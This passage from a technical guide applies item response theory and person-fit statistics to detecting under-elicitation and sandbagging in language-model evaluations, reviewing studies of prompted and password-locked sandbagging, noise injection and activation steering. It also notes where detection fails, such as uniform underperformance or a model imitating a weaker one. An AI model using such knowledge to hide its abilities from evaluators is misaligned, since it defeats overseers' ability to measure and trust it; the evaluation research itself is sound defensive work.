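If a parser fault is unrelated to difficulty and affects half of each kind of item, the estimate is just as low, but l_z is an unremarkable −0.8. A fault that affects every item equally makes the model's answers resemble those of a weaker model, so l_z is close to zero. The usual rule therefore detects only one of the four faults.

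If all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, as in the 20-item test used earlier, l_z does not depend on which items the model failed, because every pattern with the same number of right answers is equally probable. Its value is the same whether the failures are scattered or all fall on items 11 to 20.

An evaluator could also flag unusually high values, which would catch the fault on the hard items. But a language model's answers may be very regular for other reasons. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) calibrated 14 survey items on human answers and then had a language model answer them in the role of many different personas. Infit is about 1 when answers vary as much as the calibration predicts and lower when they vary less. For the model's answers, it was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the items, compared with 0.80 to 1.27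 for humans. These results are about survey items rather than individual test-takers, but they suggest that an upper cut-off for l_z should be based on values from other language models rather than on the normal distribution.

### Correcting for estimated ability

The l_z formula requires the true ability θ, but evaluators have only an estimate. They choose the estimate that makes the observed answers most probable, so the answers seem to fit better than they would at the true θ. Snijders (2001), in *Asymptotic null distribution of person fit statistics with estimated person parameter*, showed that using an estimate usually reduces the variance of such statistics, even on very long tests. The usual cut-off therefore flags fewer normal test-takers than intended and misses more abnormal ones.

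Snijders also derived a correction, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives in a simpler way. (The journal version contained an error, which Sinharay corrected in a version dated October 2026.) Let W be the numerator of l_z, w_j = a_j(θ − b_j) the weight of item j, and P′_j the rate at which P_j rises with ability. On a long test, replacing θ with its estimate θ̂ changes the numerator to approximately

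W(θ̂) ≈ W(θ) − (θ̂ − θ) Σ P′_j w_j

A lucky run of right answers changes both W(θ) and θ̂, and the second term cancels the part of the change in W(θ) that the new ability estimate explains. The variance that remains is

Var[W(θ̂)] ≈ Σ P_j(1 − P_j) w_j² − Var(θ̂) · (Σ P′_j w_j)²

Var(θ̂) is the square of the ability estimate's standard error. The first sum is the variance that ordinary l_z uses. The amount subtracted from it is never negative, so ordinary l_z generally divides by too large a number. The evaluator corrects this by dividing W(θ̂) by the square root of the smaller variance.

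In the example with suppressed easy items, the variance falls from 3.94 to 3.64 and l_z changes from −3.22 to −3.35. In the example with suppressed hard items, l_z changes from +2.24 to +2.26. The correction makes the false-alarm rate more accurate but doesn't change the conclusion in either example.

Under the 2PL, the corrected statistic effectively gives each item the weight a_j(b̄ − b_j), where b̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by each item's information about θ. It therefore compares success on the easier items with success on the harder ones. If all difficulties are equal, every weight is zero, even if the discriminations differ.

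Snijders's formula also adjusts the mean of the statistic when the evaluator uses certain other estimates of θ, such as one that includes prior information. Textbooks and software adopted this adjustment, but Sinharay argues that it is unnecessary and can cause false alarms. In his simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the statistic wrongly flagged 1.6% of test-takers with the adjustment and 1.2% without it on a 12-item test. On a 72-item test, the rates were 1.3% and 1.1%.

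On short tests, l_z also has a longer lower tail than the normal distribution. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, found that uncorrected l_z flagged fewer normal test-takers than intended, while l_z with Snijders's correction often flagged more than intended at the 1%, 2% and 5% levels. They propose three corrections that also account for the longer tail and that kept the false-alarm rate close to the target without exceeding it. An evaluator with only one model to check can instead simulate several thousand rows of answers at the model's estimated ability, re-estimate θ for each row, and use the 5th percentile of the resulting l_z values as the cut-off.

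### Errors in the calibration

All these corrections treat the item difficulties and discriminations as known. Braeken and van Laar (2025) point out in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* that evaluators usually calibrate the items on data that include the abnormal test-takers. If a third of the models in a calibration set had a faulty prompt, their failures would raise the estimated difficulty of the affected items, so a new model with the same fault would look more normal.

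In "A Two-Step Method Based on lz*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents", Chen, Liu and Liu (2026) cite a study in which the corrected l_z detected 96% of the students who were not trying when they were 10% of the sample, but only 76% when they were 30%. To address this, they sort the students into groups with a clustering algorithm, calibrate the items on the group that seems to be trying, and then calculate the statistic. Evaluators of language models largely avoid this problem if they calibrate only on runs under the reference condition.

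### Tests for a specific fault

l_z is a general-purpose statistic, and a general-purpose test is usually weaker than one designed for a particular fault. To see how well it detects scores that are too low, Drasgow and colleagues took real exam records and replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of each candidate's answers with random ones. They caught more of the altered records when they had replaced more answers and when the candidate was more able. Random answers change a weak candidate's record very little, so there is less to detect.

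*Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* (Drasgow and Levine, 1986) compared two versions of the l_z statistic with the best possible test for each kind of fault. When cheating had made scores too high, one version caught about 65% as many cases as the best possible test at low false-alarm rates. When reading problems or poor test-taking strategies had made scores too low, both versions did far worse than the best possible test. Under-elicitation also lowers scores, so l_z is weakest at detecting the kind of fault evaluators most need to find.

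The best test for a specific fault is a likelihood ratio. As Braeken and van Laar explain, it divides the probability of the answers under a model of that fault by their probability under the ordinary IRT model. When the evaluator knows what kind of fault to expect, Sinharay also recommends more specific statistics, including one that compares a test-taker's ability on two sets of items.

In the example, the fault that affected half of each kind of item gave an l_z of only −0.8. Suppose those ten items, five easy and five hard, are the ones with numerical answers, which the evaluator labelled before the test because the parser might reject digits. The model gets two of them right, both easy, and seven of the other ten, four easy and three hard. Estimated separately, θ is −1.68 for the numerical items and 1.05 for the rest. Allowing two abilities instead of one raises the log-likelihood from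 −13.1 to −9.8. Twice this increase is 6.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, although the approximation is rough with only 20 items.

This works only if the evaluator chooses the labels without looking at the answers. With 20 items there are 184,756 ways to pick ten, and some of them will produce a large gap by chance. The evaluator also can't tell from the result which set of items is faulty, since a model that had memorised some of the non-numerical questions could produce the same gap.

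Which wrong answers a candidate chooses can also be informative. In the experiment with random answers, a version of the statistic that took account of these choices detected low scores better than one based only on right and wrong. For language models, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes how Llama-3-8B mostly chose options in one position when told to sandbag, although its honest answers were spread almost evenly across positions. Right-or-wrong scoring discards this evidence. However, according to the paper, a sophisticated sandbagger could imitate a normal spread of answers as well as a normal accuracy.

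### Prompted sandbagging on safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports the most extensive test of person-fit statistics on language models. It uses answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Removing items that every model passed or every model failed left 5,067.

They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, treating the safe response as the right answer. With so few models per item, an ordinary fit can give some items implausibly high discriminations, so they regularised it with priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones. To check the effect, they split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept 76% of their discrimination in the other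 half with regularisation, but only 38% without it.

The sandbagging experiment used 196 HarmBench items. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. They wrote three versions of the prompt: a plain instruction, one that gave the model a persona, and one that offered an incentive. They applied each version in three ways. Uniform runs included the prompt with every item, targeted runs included it only with items from the harm category on which the model normally did worst, and triggered runs included it only with items that contained a certain phrase.

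The auditor did not know which runs were sandbagged and had no normal run of the suspect model for comparison. The cut-off for l_z was −0.87, the 10th percentile among 171 models that had not received the prompts, so the test would wrongly flag 10% of such models. The 10th percentile of the standard normal distribution is −1.28. We would expect a cut-off closer to zero if estimating θ reduces the variance of l_z. An auditor who used −1.28 would probably have missed more sandbagged runs.

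| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit analysis flagged nearly all of the selective sandbagging runs but only about a third of the uniform runs. That agrees with the worked example, in which a fault on every item left l_z close to zero. The incentive prompt was an exception, perhaps because it affected some answers more than others. Each cell has only 10 or 11 runs, so the rates are imprecise. For instance, two flags in 11 runs are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 48%.

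The results held with fewer than the full 196 items. With 100 items and the plain prompt, l_z flagged all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform runs.

A 10% false-positive rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, five of which sandbag selectively. A test that detects 90% of sandbagging models would flag four or five of these and nine or ten of the others, so about two in three flags would be wrong. The researchers describe the 10% rate as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine. A flag is best treated as a reason to examine the model more closely.

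### Comparing a model with its own past

An auditor who has an earlier estimate of a model's ability can check whether that ability has changed. The researchers re-estimated ability from 40 items and flagged a run if the change exceeded the smallest difference that a test that long can detect at that ability level.

Under the uniform prompts, the median change in estimated ability was 1.69 logits and the largest was 3.94. Under the selective prompts, the change was only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. The ability comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. A combined rule, which flags a run if either test does, caught 94% to 97% of runs in each scope. It also raises more false alarms than l_z alone, because it flags every genuine model that l_z flags and any others that fail the ability comparison.

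The two tests work well together because a uniform change affects the overall level of performance, while a selective one mainly affects the pattern of answers. But the ability comparison needs an earlier estimate from when the model was performing normally. A newly released model has no such record, and if a model also sandbagged on the earlier test, its ability will appear stable.

A third method, the response fingerprint, compares answers item by item. The auditor stores each model's answers to a fixed set of items, gives the same items to a service that claims to offer one of those models, and finds the stored model whose answers agree best with the service's. This can reveal a substitution even when the two models have nearly the same ability. A 40-item ability test on each benchmark separated all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, and those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052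 items across all the benchmarks.

The researchers collected new answers to 500 items from 16 services and correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models. The remaining two catalogue entries apparently served the same model under different names. Their answers differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than each entry's own answers differed when the researchers repeated the test.

An auditor first has to measure how much a model's answers normally vary between runs. The median disagreement between repeated runs of one model was 2.8% on a benchmark scored by a classifier, but 25% on TruthfulQA, which was scored by text similarity to reference answers. The choice of baseline can affect the conclusion. One service disagreed with its own TruthfulQA answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers concluded that the service had changed because their baseline from resampling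 was 2.0%, but the difference is much less striking against the 25% median.

In ability estimation, a fingerprint is mainly useful for finding the items on which a model's answers have changed between runs. It cannot reveal a fault present in both runs. For example, a parser that has always rejected numerical answers will produce the same wrong scores each time.

### From safety scores to capability tests

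These detection rates apply to capability tests only by analogy. A right answer on HarmBench is a refusal, so the "ability" in the experiment is refusal strictness. The prompts raised it, whereas sandbagging on a capability test lowers the score.

The 2PL is symmetrical, so we can apply the refusal results to capability tests by exchanging right and wrong answers. The targeted prompts made models refuse in the category where they had refused least. The equivalent on a capability test would be a model that fails questions in its strongest subject, which resembles the suppression of easy items in the worked example, where l_z works well. A model that conceals its most advanced knowledge would be more like the case where hard items were suppressed, which l_z does not flag. The targeted runs did not test an equivalent of this case, so their 90% detection rate could be much too high for a model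 that hides dangerous expertise.

The experiment also tested only models following a prompt, not models trained to sandbag or to evade these tests. The researchers warn that models able to vary their answers more strategically might be harder to catch. In the worked example, a model with θ = 1 that deliberately imitated a weaker one could answer three easy items correctly and no hard ones, which would give it an l_z of +0.4.

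Even a correct flag doesn't reveal the model's true ability. The model that solved three easy and five hard items had an l_z of −3.2 and an estimated θ of −0.51. If a fault suppressed its performance on the easy items, −0.51 is too low, and the hard items give the better estimate of 1. But a weak model that had memorised five of the hard items could produce the same answers. In that case −0.51 would be too high, and the easy items would put its ability at about −1.85.

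Sinharay advises against relying on person-fit statistics alone as evidence of cheating in exams and recommends combining them with seating charts, video surveillance or interviews. An evaluator of a language model can read the saved outputs on the surprising items, replace the hard questions with new ones of similar difficulty, and repeat the easy ones under another elicitation condition. If the model still solves hard questions it cannot have seen, and its performance on the easy ones recovers, suppression is much more likely than memorisation.

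## Computing a corrected ability estimate

After flagging items or answers as faulty, an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give them. Every choice depends on an assumption about what the model would have done under proper elicitation.

In the 20-item example, a model with θ = 1 loses 2 logits on items 11 to 20, so its expected score is 7.3 on the first ten items and 2.7 on the last ten. An evaluator who ignores this loss estimates θ = 0 with a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval, from −0.88 to 0.88, excludes the true ability.

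### Dropping the flagged items

The simplest correction is to drop the under-eliciting items and estimate ability from the rest. Without items 11 to 20, the evaluator solves 10σ(θ) = 7.3 and gets θ = 1. The standard error is one over the square root of the information, Σ a²P(1 − P). Ten items with P = 0.73 give an information of 1.97, so the standard error is 0.71.

Dropping half the test removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, which increases the overall error when the fault is small. The table gives the typical error of the estimate, which is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and its variance.

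| Shift on half the items | Typical error, 20 items | Typical error, 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0, all items kept | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, all items kept | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 1, all items kept | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 2, all items kept | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Any size, faulty half dropped | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Dropping the faulty half of the items improves the ability estimate once the shift exceeds about 1 logit on the 20-item test, or about 0.3 logits on the 200-item test. An evaluator with thousands of items should therefore drop even mildly faulty ones.

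This correction assumes that the remaining items are sound and that they measure the same ability as the dropped ones. If the evaluator drops every question with a numerical answer because of a parser fault, the remaining items provide little evidence about the model's arithmetic, and the new estimate measures a narrower skill than the old one.

### Estimating the shift

An evaluator can instead keep the flagged items and estimate a common shift δ for them, with δ = 0 for the others. This does not improve the estimate of θ if the model's own answers are the only source of information about δ. For any value of θ, some value of δ reproduces the score on the flagged half, so only the first ten items affect the estimate of θ, which is again 1 with a standard error of 0.71. The estimated shift is 2 with a standard error of 1.0, which is compatible with anything from almost no fault to a loss of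 4 logits.

Outside information about δ makes the flagged items useful again. Suppose reference models took the test with and without the fault, and the fault lowered their ability estimates by 2 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between models. The flagged half alone gives an estimate of −1 for θ − δ, with a variance of 0.51. Adding back the 2 logits gives θ = 1, and the uncertainty about δ raises the variance to 0.51 + 0.25 = 0.76. The evaluator then weights each half by one over its variance, which gives the sound half 60% of the weight and the flagged half 40%. The combined standard error is 0.55. Knowing δ exactly would only reduce this to 0.50, so a rough estimate of δ provides most of the possible gain in precision.

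The correction can be wrong if the new model does not resemble the reference models. If the new model loses only 1 logit, the evaluator adds back 1 logit too many, and the combined estimate is about 0.4 logits too high. With a token cap, the estimate would probably be too low, because newer models tend to lose more under a cap than the older reference models did. An evaluator who suspects such a difference can use a larger standard deviation, but raising it from 0.5 to 2 logits increases the standard error to 0.68, which is hardly better than dropping the items.

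### Robust estimators

Robust estimators do not require the evaluator to say which items are faulty. They solve the usual equation for θ with an extra weight on each item:

Σ η(t_j) a_j (X_j − P_j) = 0, where t_j = a_j(θ − b_j)

Sinharay gives the two common weight functions. The biweight is η(t) = (1 − t²/16)² when t is between −4 and 4, and zero otherwise. The Huber weight is 1 when t is between −1 and 1, and 1/|t| otherwise.

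These methods weight each answer only by how far the item's difficulty is from the model's ability, so a success and a failure on the same item get the same weight. People often describe the methods as downweighting surprising answers, but they downweight all answers to items far from the model's ability, which are the only items that can produce very surprising answers. When every item has the same difficulty and discrimination, as in the 20-item test, all the weights are equal and the robust estimate is still 0.

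The method can help when a model loses credit on a few very easy items. For example, a model that solves all ten easy items (difficulty −2) and five of ten hard items (difficulty 1) has an estimated ability of 1.16. If a parser rejects three of its correct answers to the easy items, the ordinary estimate falls to 0.17. The Huber estimate is 0.64 and the biweight estimate is 0.72, so each recovers about half of the loss. The standard error of the biweight estimate is 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary one.

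This small loss of precision is typical. *Robust estimation of the latent trait in graded response models*, which extends the method to items with more than two possible scores, found that both weightings reduced bias under various disturbances without substantially increasing the standard error. The biweight usually left slightly less bias. The Huber weights are safer when the calculation might not converge, for example because nearly all the responses are the same.

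When a fault affects many items, robust weighting can make the estimate worse. In the person-fit example, a model with θ = 1 solved three of ten easy items (b = −1) and five of ten hard ones (b = 1). Its ordinary estimate was −0.51, its biweight estimate was −0.92, and its Huber estimate was −1.05. The provisional ability is low, so the hard items are far from it and the estimators discount them, even though only the answers to those items reflect the model's real ability. Robust estimators are therefore best used only for scattered errors.

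### An upper limit to success

Under the 2PL, a strong model is almost certain to solve a very easy item, so one failure there lowers its estimate a lot. The four-parameter model allows for occasional slips by limiting the chance of success to d:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With no guessing (c = 0) and d = 0.95, the model whose answers to easy items the parser rejected gets an estimate of 0.62, close to the Huber result.

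The limit barely corrects for a large fault. In the 20-item example, setting d = 0.95 on every item raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.11. A separate limit of 0.37 for items 11 to 20 could match their success rate, since 0.37 × 73% is 27%. This limit would be right if the parser lost 63% of correct answers at random. But such items provide little information about ability even when the evaluator knows d, because the parser causes most failures. The standard error from all 20 items is then 0.67, compared with 0.50 for a shift of known size.

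An upper limit also changes the estimates of fully elicited models. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021) raise this objection about examinees who neither guess nor make careless errors in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*. A fully elicited model that scores 14.6 out of 20 should have an estimate of 1, but an upper limit of d = 0.95 raises it to 1.21.

The evidence from human tests is mixed. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced the upper limit and tried it on four data sets. It improved the likelihood in only two and generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged. Loken and Rulison, in *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, generated data that did have an upper limit. Ability estimates from models with and without the limit still correlated almost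 perfectly, but for the strongest and weakest test-takers, the confidence intervals from the model without the limit contained the true value less often than they should. The high correlation is reassuring if the goal is a ranking, but an evaluator deciding whether a strong model exceeds a danger threshold needs accurate intervals.

### Examinees who do not try

Educational researchers have studied low effort by test takers for decades, because many tests have no consequences for them. Some students click an answer within a few seconds, too fast to have read the question. Researchers call this rapid guessing and detect it from response times.

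Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, built it into IRT with the effort-moderated model, which assumes that each answer comes from one of two processes. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* writes it as

P_ij = F_ij[c_j + (1 − c_j)σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))] + (1 − F_ij)/h_j

F_ij is 1 if person i spent at least the threshold time on item j and 0 otherwise, and h_j is the number of answer options. For a rapid guess, the probability does not depend on θ, so the answer has no effect on the ability estimate. The model therefore in effect deletes individual rapid guesses but still counts the item for everyone who took it seriously.

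Wise and DeMars compared the effort-moderated model with the standard three-parameter model in two studies, one with real data and one with simulated data. The effort-moderated model fitted better and estimated the item parameters and the test's precision more accurately. Its ability estimates also agreed better with other measures of the same proficiency.

*Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) measured how much bias the approach removes. The study simulated two groups of 1,000 people taking a 20-item test, with 1,000 datasets for each of 12 conditions. In the hardest condition, the groups differed by one standard deviation in ability, 15% of all answers were rapid guesses, and the more able group guessed more. Ignoring the guesses made the estimated gap 0.154 too small. Deleting answers given in under five seconds made it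 0.027 too small, and using item-specific time thresholds instead made it 0.029 too large. The standard error rose only from 0.052 to 0.055 with the five-second threshold and 0.057 with the item-specific ones.

Adding each person's overall level of effort to the statistical model while leaving the rapid guesses in the data hardly helped, with an error of about −0.149. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a language model sandbags cannot correct its score without also knowing which answers the sandbagging affected.

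These results come close to a best case because simulated guesses took about 3.5 seconds and serious answers usually took 15 to 40, so the thresholds separated them well. In a real sample of 478 former students, rapid guesses made up only about 3% of answers. Correcting for them lowered the estimated gap between two groups from 0.66 to as little as 0.59, a small change relative to the uncorrected 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.90.

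Response time is less reliable in practice. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which various threshold methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of answers. *Assessing the Accuracy of Parameter Estimates in the Presence of Rapid Guessing* (Rios, 2021) simulated error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Under most conditions, failing to detect rapid guesses biased the ability estimates more than deleting serious answers did. Rios therefore suggests that generous thresholds, which flag more answers as rapid guesses, may be better than strict ones.

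### A test with known answers

Wise and Kuhfeld (2020), in *Using Retest Data to Evaluate and Improve Effort‐Moderated Scoring*, checked the correction against real performance. In the archives of a school test, they found over 5,000 cases in which a student took the test twice within a day and made rapid guesses on at least 10% of the answers the first time but none the second time. A student's ability hardly changes in a day, so the retest shows roughly what the first score should have been.

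Standard effort-moderated scoring accounted for only about a third of the distortion. More generous time thresholds accounted for two-thirds or more, but not all of it. Wise and Kuhfeld infer that some students also gave less than full effort on slower answers. The scoring model treats every answer slower than the threshold as a full attempt, so it misses this partial effort. In *A method for identifying partial test-taking engagement* (2021), they warn that corrected scores deserve less trust when partial effort affects the remaining answers.

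The same thing would happen to a language model evaluation that removed only obvious failures. A short token budget cuts off some solutions, which the evaluator can see in the output. It may also make the model skip a check or choose a cruder method on questions it does finish. Deleting the cut-off answers does not correct the score for skipped checks or cruder methods.

The retest design also applies directly to language models. An evaluator can apply the correction to a model's runs under a poor condition and compare the result with the same model's runs under the reference condition. If the correction recovers only a third of the gap between the two conditions, the evaluator should not trust it on a model that has no reference runs.

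### Signs of effort in a language model

The time a language model takes to answer depends partly on hardware and server load. The number of tokens it writes before answering is a better counterpart to human response time, because each token takes more computation. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) gives some reason to expect very short outputs to signal failure. When researchers made DeepSeek-V3 answer logic problems directly, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the problems grew. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, stayed nearly perfect.

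But output length does not always track how demanding a question is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared reasoning tokens with human response times on problems that involve inferring explanations. The two were correlated even after adjusting for question length, with p < 0.001 for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) made a similar comparison on 50 items with invented words. One model, o4-mini, used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence across models. Even a strong correlation with human difficulty would not show that a model writes less when it underperforms, because a sandbagging model might reason at length about which wrong answer looks plausible.

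Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, instead use the length of a model's reasoning to help estimate its ability. They gave mathematics problems to more than 80 open models and estimated each model's ability together with its "speed", a tendency to write short reasoning. Length was informative because more capable models wrote more in their data. The extra information made calibration more stable with few models. With 50 models, the error in the discriminations was 3.9, compared with 28.8 for ordinary IRT, whose estimates were unusable. The new method was slightly worse than ordinary IRT with 75 models and slightly better with 100 or more.

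This approach could worsen the underestimate caused by under-elicitation. If a prompt asks for brief answers, the short reasoning counts as evidence of low ability in the statistical model and lowers the estimate further, whereas the effort-moderated model would exclude those answers. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get hard items wrong, which may violate the assumption that length and ability are related in the same way for every model.

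Evaluators can often find refusals, cut-off solutions and parser errors in saved outputs, which are more direct evidence than response length. These markers identify particular faults much better than response time identifies low effort in people. However, nearly every answer they mark is a failure, a drawback that rapid guesses largely lack.

### How false flags raise the estimate

Assuming a shift that sound items don't have is much more harmful than deleting those items. Suppose that all 20 items are sound and the model with θ = 1 gets the expected 14.6 right. If an evaluator drops ten items chosen without looking at the answers, the expected estimate is still about 1, and the standard error rises from 0.50 to 0.71. If the evaluator instead keeps those ten items and assumes that they have a shift of 2, the estimate rises to 2.24.

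Deleting items biases the ability estimate when the model's answers influence which items are deleted. For example, an evaluator might split the sound test in half and drop the half on which the model did worse. The better half has about 8.1 right answers out of ten on average, which corresponds to an ability of about 1.4 logits, and the extra 0.4 logits are due entirely to chance.

Deleting only failures raises the estimate every time. Under the 2PL, the most likely ability satisfies

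Σ a_j X_j = Σ a_j P_j(θ)

A failed item adds nothing to the left side and a positive amount, a_j P_j, to the right. Removing it makes the right side too small at the old estimate, and since every P_j rises with θ, the estimate must rise to restore the balance. This happens whether or not poor elicitation contributed to the failure. With 10 right answers out of 20, deleting one failure raises the estimate from 0 to 0.11, deleting five raises it to 0.69, and deleting all ten leaves no finite estimate.

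Rerunning only the failed items has a similar effect. A fully elicited model with θ = 0 fails about ten of the 20 items and solves about five of those on a second attempt. If the evaluator counts these as successes, the score is 15 out of 20 and the estimate is 1.10. A fair rerun also repeats the items the model solved and uses the new result for every item.

The effort-moderated model limits this problem because people get some rapid guesses right. In the German sample, 32% to 34% of the flagged answers were correct, so deleting them removed successes as well as failures. But Welling and colleagues note that the method assumes rapid guessing happens at random, although it tends to be more common among weaker test-takers and on harder items. A language model might likewise run out of tokens mainly on problems it could not have solved with any budget. Treating those answers as missing would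 then overestimate its ability.

The evaluator can avoid most of this by dropping all items of an affected kind, including those the model solved. For example, if the token cap cut off the model's answers to some long problems, the evaluator would drop every problem whose reference solution exceeds a certain length. If the evaluator can raise the cap or fix the parser, it is better to do that and score the whole set again, because a measured result requires fewer assumptions than a corrected one.

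### What to report

The report should give the raw estimate first, because it involves the fewest decisions by the evaluator, and then the corrected one. Readers need to know what rule the evaluator used to flag items, whether that rule predates the scores, and how many successes and failures it removed. If a large share of the removed answers were failures, readers can judge whether the correction simply deleted bad results.

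Where the correction depends on an assumed shift, a range is more informative than a single figure. In the 20-item example, fixing δ for items 11 to 20 and using the total score of 10 gives these estimates:

| Assumed shift δ | Estimated θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.58 |

Each extra logit of assumed shift adds half a logit to the ability estimate, because the shift applies to half the test. The standard errors barely change, so they don't reveal that the choice of δ could move the estimate by more than a logit. The plausible values of δ should come from reference models or from the same model's runs under a repaired condition. If the evaluator has neither, dropping the affected items is safer than guessing δ.

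A second range should cover faults in the items that the evaluator kept. If faults also lower performance on items 1 to 10 by c logits, the estimate based on them should be 1 + c. An evaluator who thinks c lies between 0 and 0.5 would report the raw estimate of 0 (standard error 0.45), a corrected estimate of 1 (standard error 0.71) based on the ten unaffected items, and a range of 1 to 1.5 to allow for possible losses on those items. For a safety decision, the upper end of that range matters most, along with its sampling error, which extends the 95% interval to about 2.9.

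## Intervening inside the model to recover suppressed answers

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can sometimes test the assumption behind a corrected score by changing the computation that produces the answers. If the model works out the right answer and a later step replaces it with a wrong one, disturbing that step should raise the score. A model that lacks the skill should not improve, because it has no right answer to uncover.

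An intervention that removes r logits of the elicitation shift and damages the skill by g logits changes the logit of success by r − g. An unsuppressed model has no shift to remove, so its score should fall or stay level, and a rise suggests suppression. This inference fails if g is at least as large as r, or if the intervention also helps unsuppressed models. Experiments from 2026 give reason to worry about both.

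A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers that later layers read and update. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. An activation-level intervention changes the activations or the attention heads' outputs during a run. For example, an evaluator can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer, or switch off an attention head by setting its output to zero. A weight-level intervention changes the model's parameters, either by adding random noise or by fine-tuning. The two kinds overlap, because adding the same steering vector in every run has the same effect as adding a parameter to the model. Success after either kind of intervention therefore comes from a modified model and is indirect evidence about θ.

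### Noise in the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried the least targeted intervention. They reasoned that random noise should almost never substantially improve a model already performing at full ability, but should sometimes disrupt sandbagging before it ruins the underlying skill. They added a random number to each parameter, raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the process with five sets of noise. Their improvement ratio is the highest accuracy of any noisy version divided by the accuracy without noise.

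The tests covered models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Under honest prompts, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. When the prompt told the models to underperform, it was between 1.18 and 10.29. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password, and about 1.0 with it. In another test, Mistral Large could read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 school-level problems, and two noisy versions solved all 30.

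The ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it can exaggerate how much skill the noise recovered. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 on science questions means that its accuracy without noise was below 10%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. On four-option questions, noise that only made the model guess at random would raise its accuracy to 25%, which would give a ratio of more than 2.5. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy with noise and compare it with chance.

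Recovery was also uneven. As Tice and colleagues tried more sets of noise at one strength, up to 100, the best result kept improving, but at no consistent rate across models. They noted that prompted and password-locked models may recover at different rates. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) later found a much larger difference, with noise recovering at most 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy in tests on eleven password-locked models.

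*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested noise on both kinds of sandbagging. Under sandbagging prompts, noise raised MMLU accuracy by 9 to 29 percentage points in three models and lowered it by 1 point in a fourth. With noise, two password-locked models scored only 15.6% and 15.5%, and two circuit-broken models scored 0.0% and 0.1%. Circuit-broken models have extra training that makes their internal activations, as well as their answers, differ without the password.

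The password-locked models still had the skill. They scored 57.0% and 50.3% after a response prefill, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply to commit it to answering correctly. These results may differ from the 2024 results partly because the researchers chose the noise differently. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned it on separate questions, while Tice and colleagues reported the best result on the questions they were scoring.

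Other tests were also discouraging. Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, found noise "surprisingly ineffective" on a set of test problems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, noise looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that noise would have worked for auditors without that knowledge.

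### Setting an activation to its honest value

Steering is more targeted than noise, but the evaluator has to know which direction to steer in. Le and colleagues ran each model with and without honest behaviour and subtracted the average sandbagging activation from the average honest one. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction v. The coordinate of an activation h along v is the number h·v, and their method, reference-grafting, replaces it with its average honest value t:

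h → h − (h·v)v + tv

In the password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero, a common way to remove a direction, moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 34% of the gap on average. An evaluator who tried only that intervention might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

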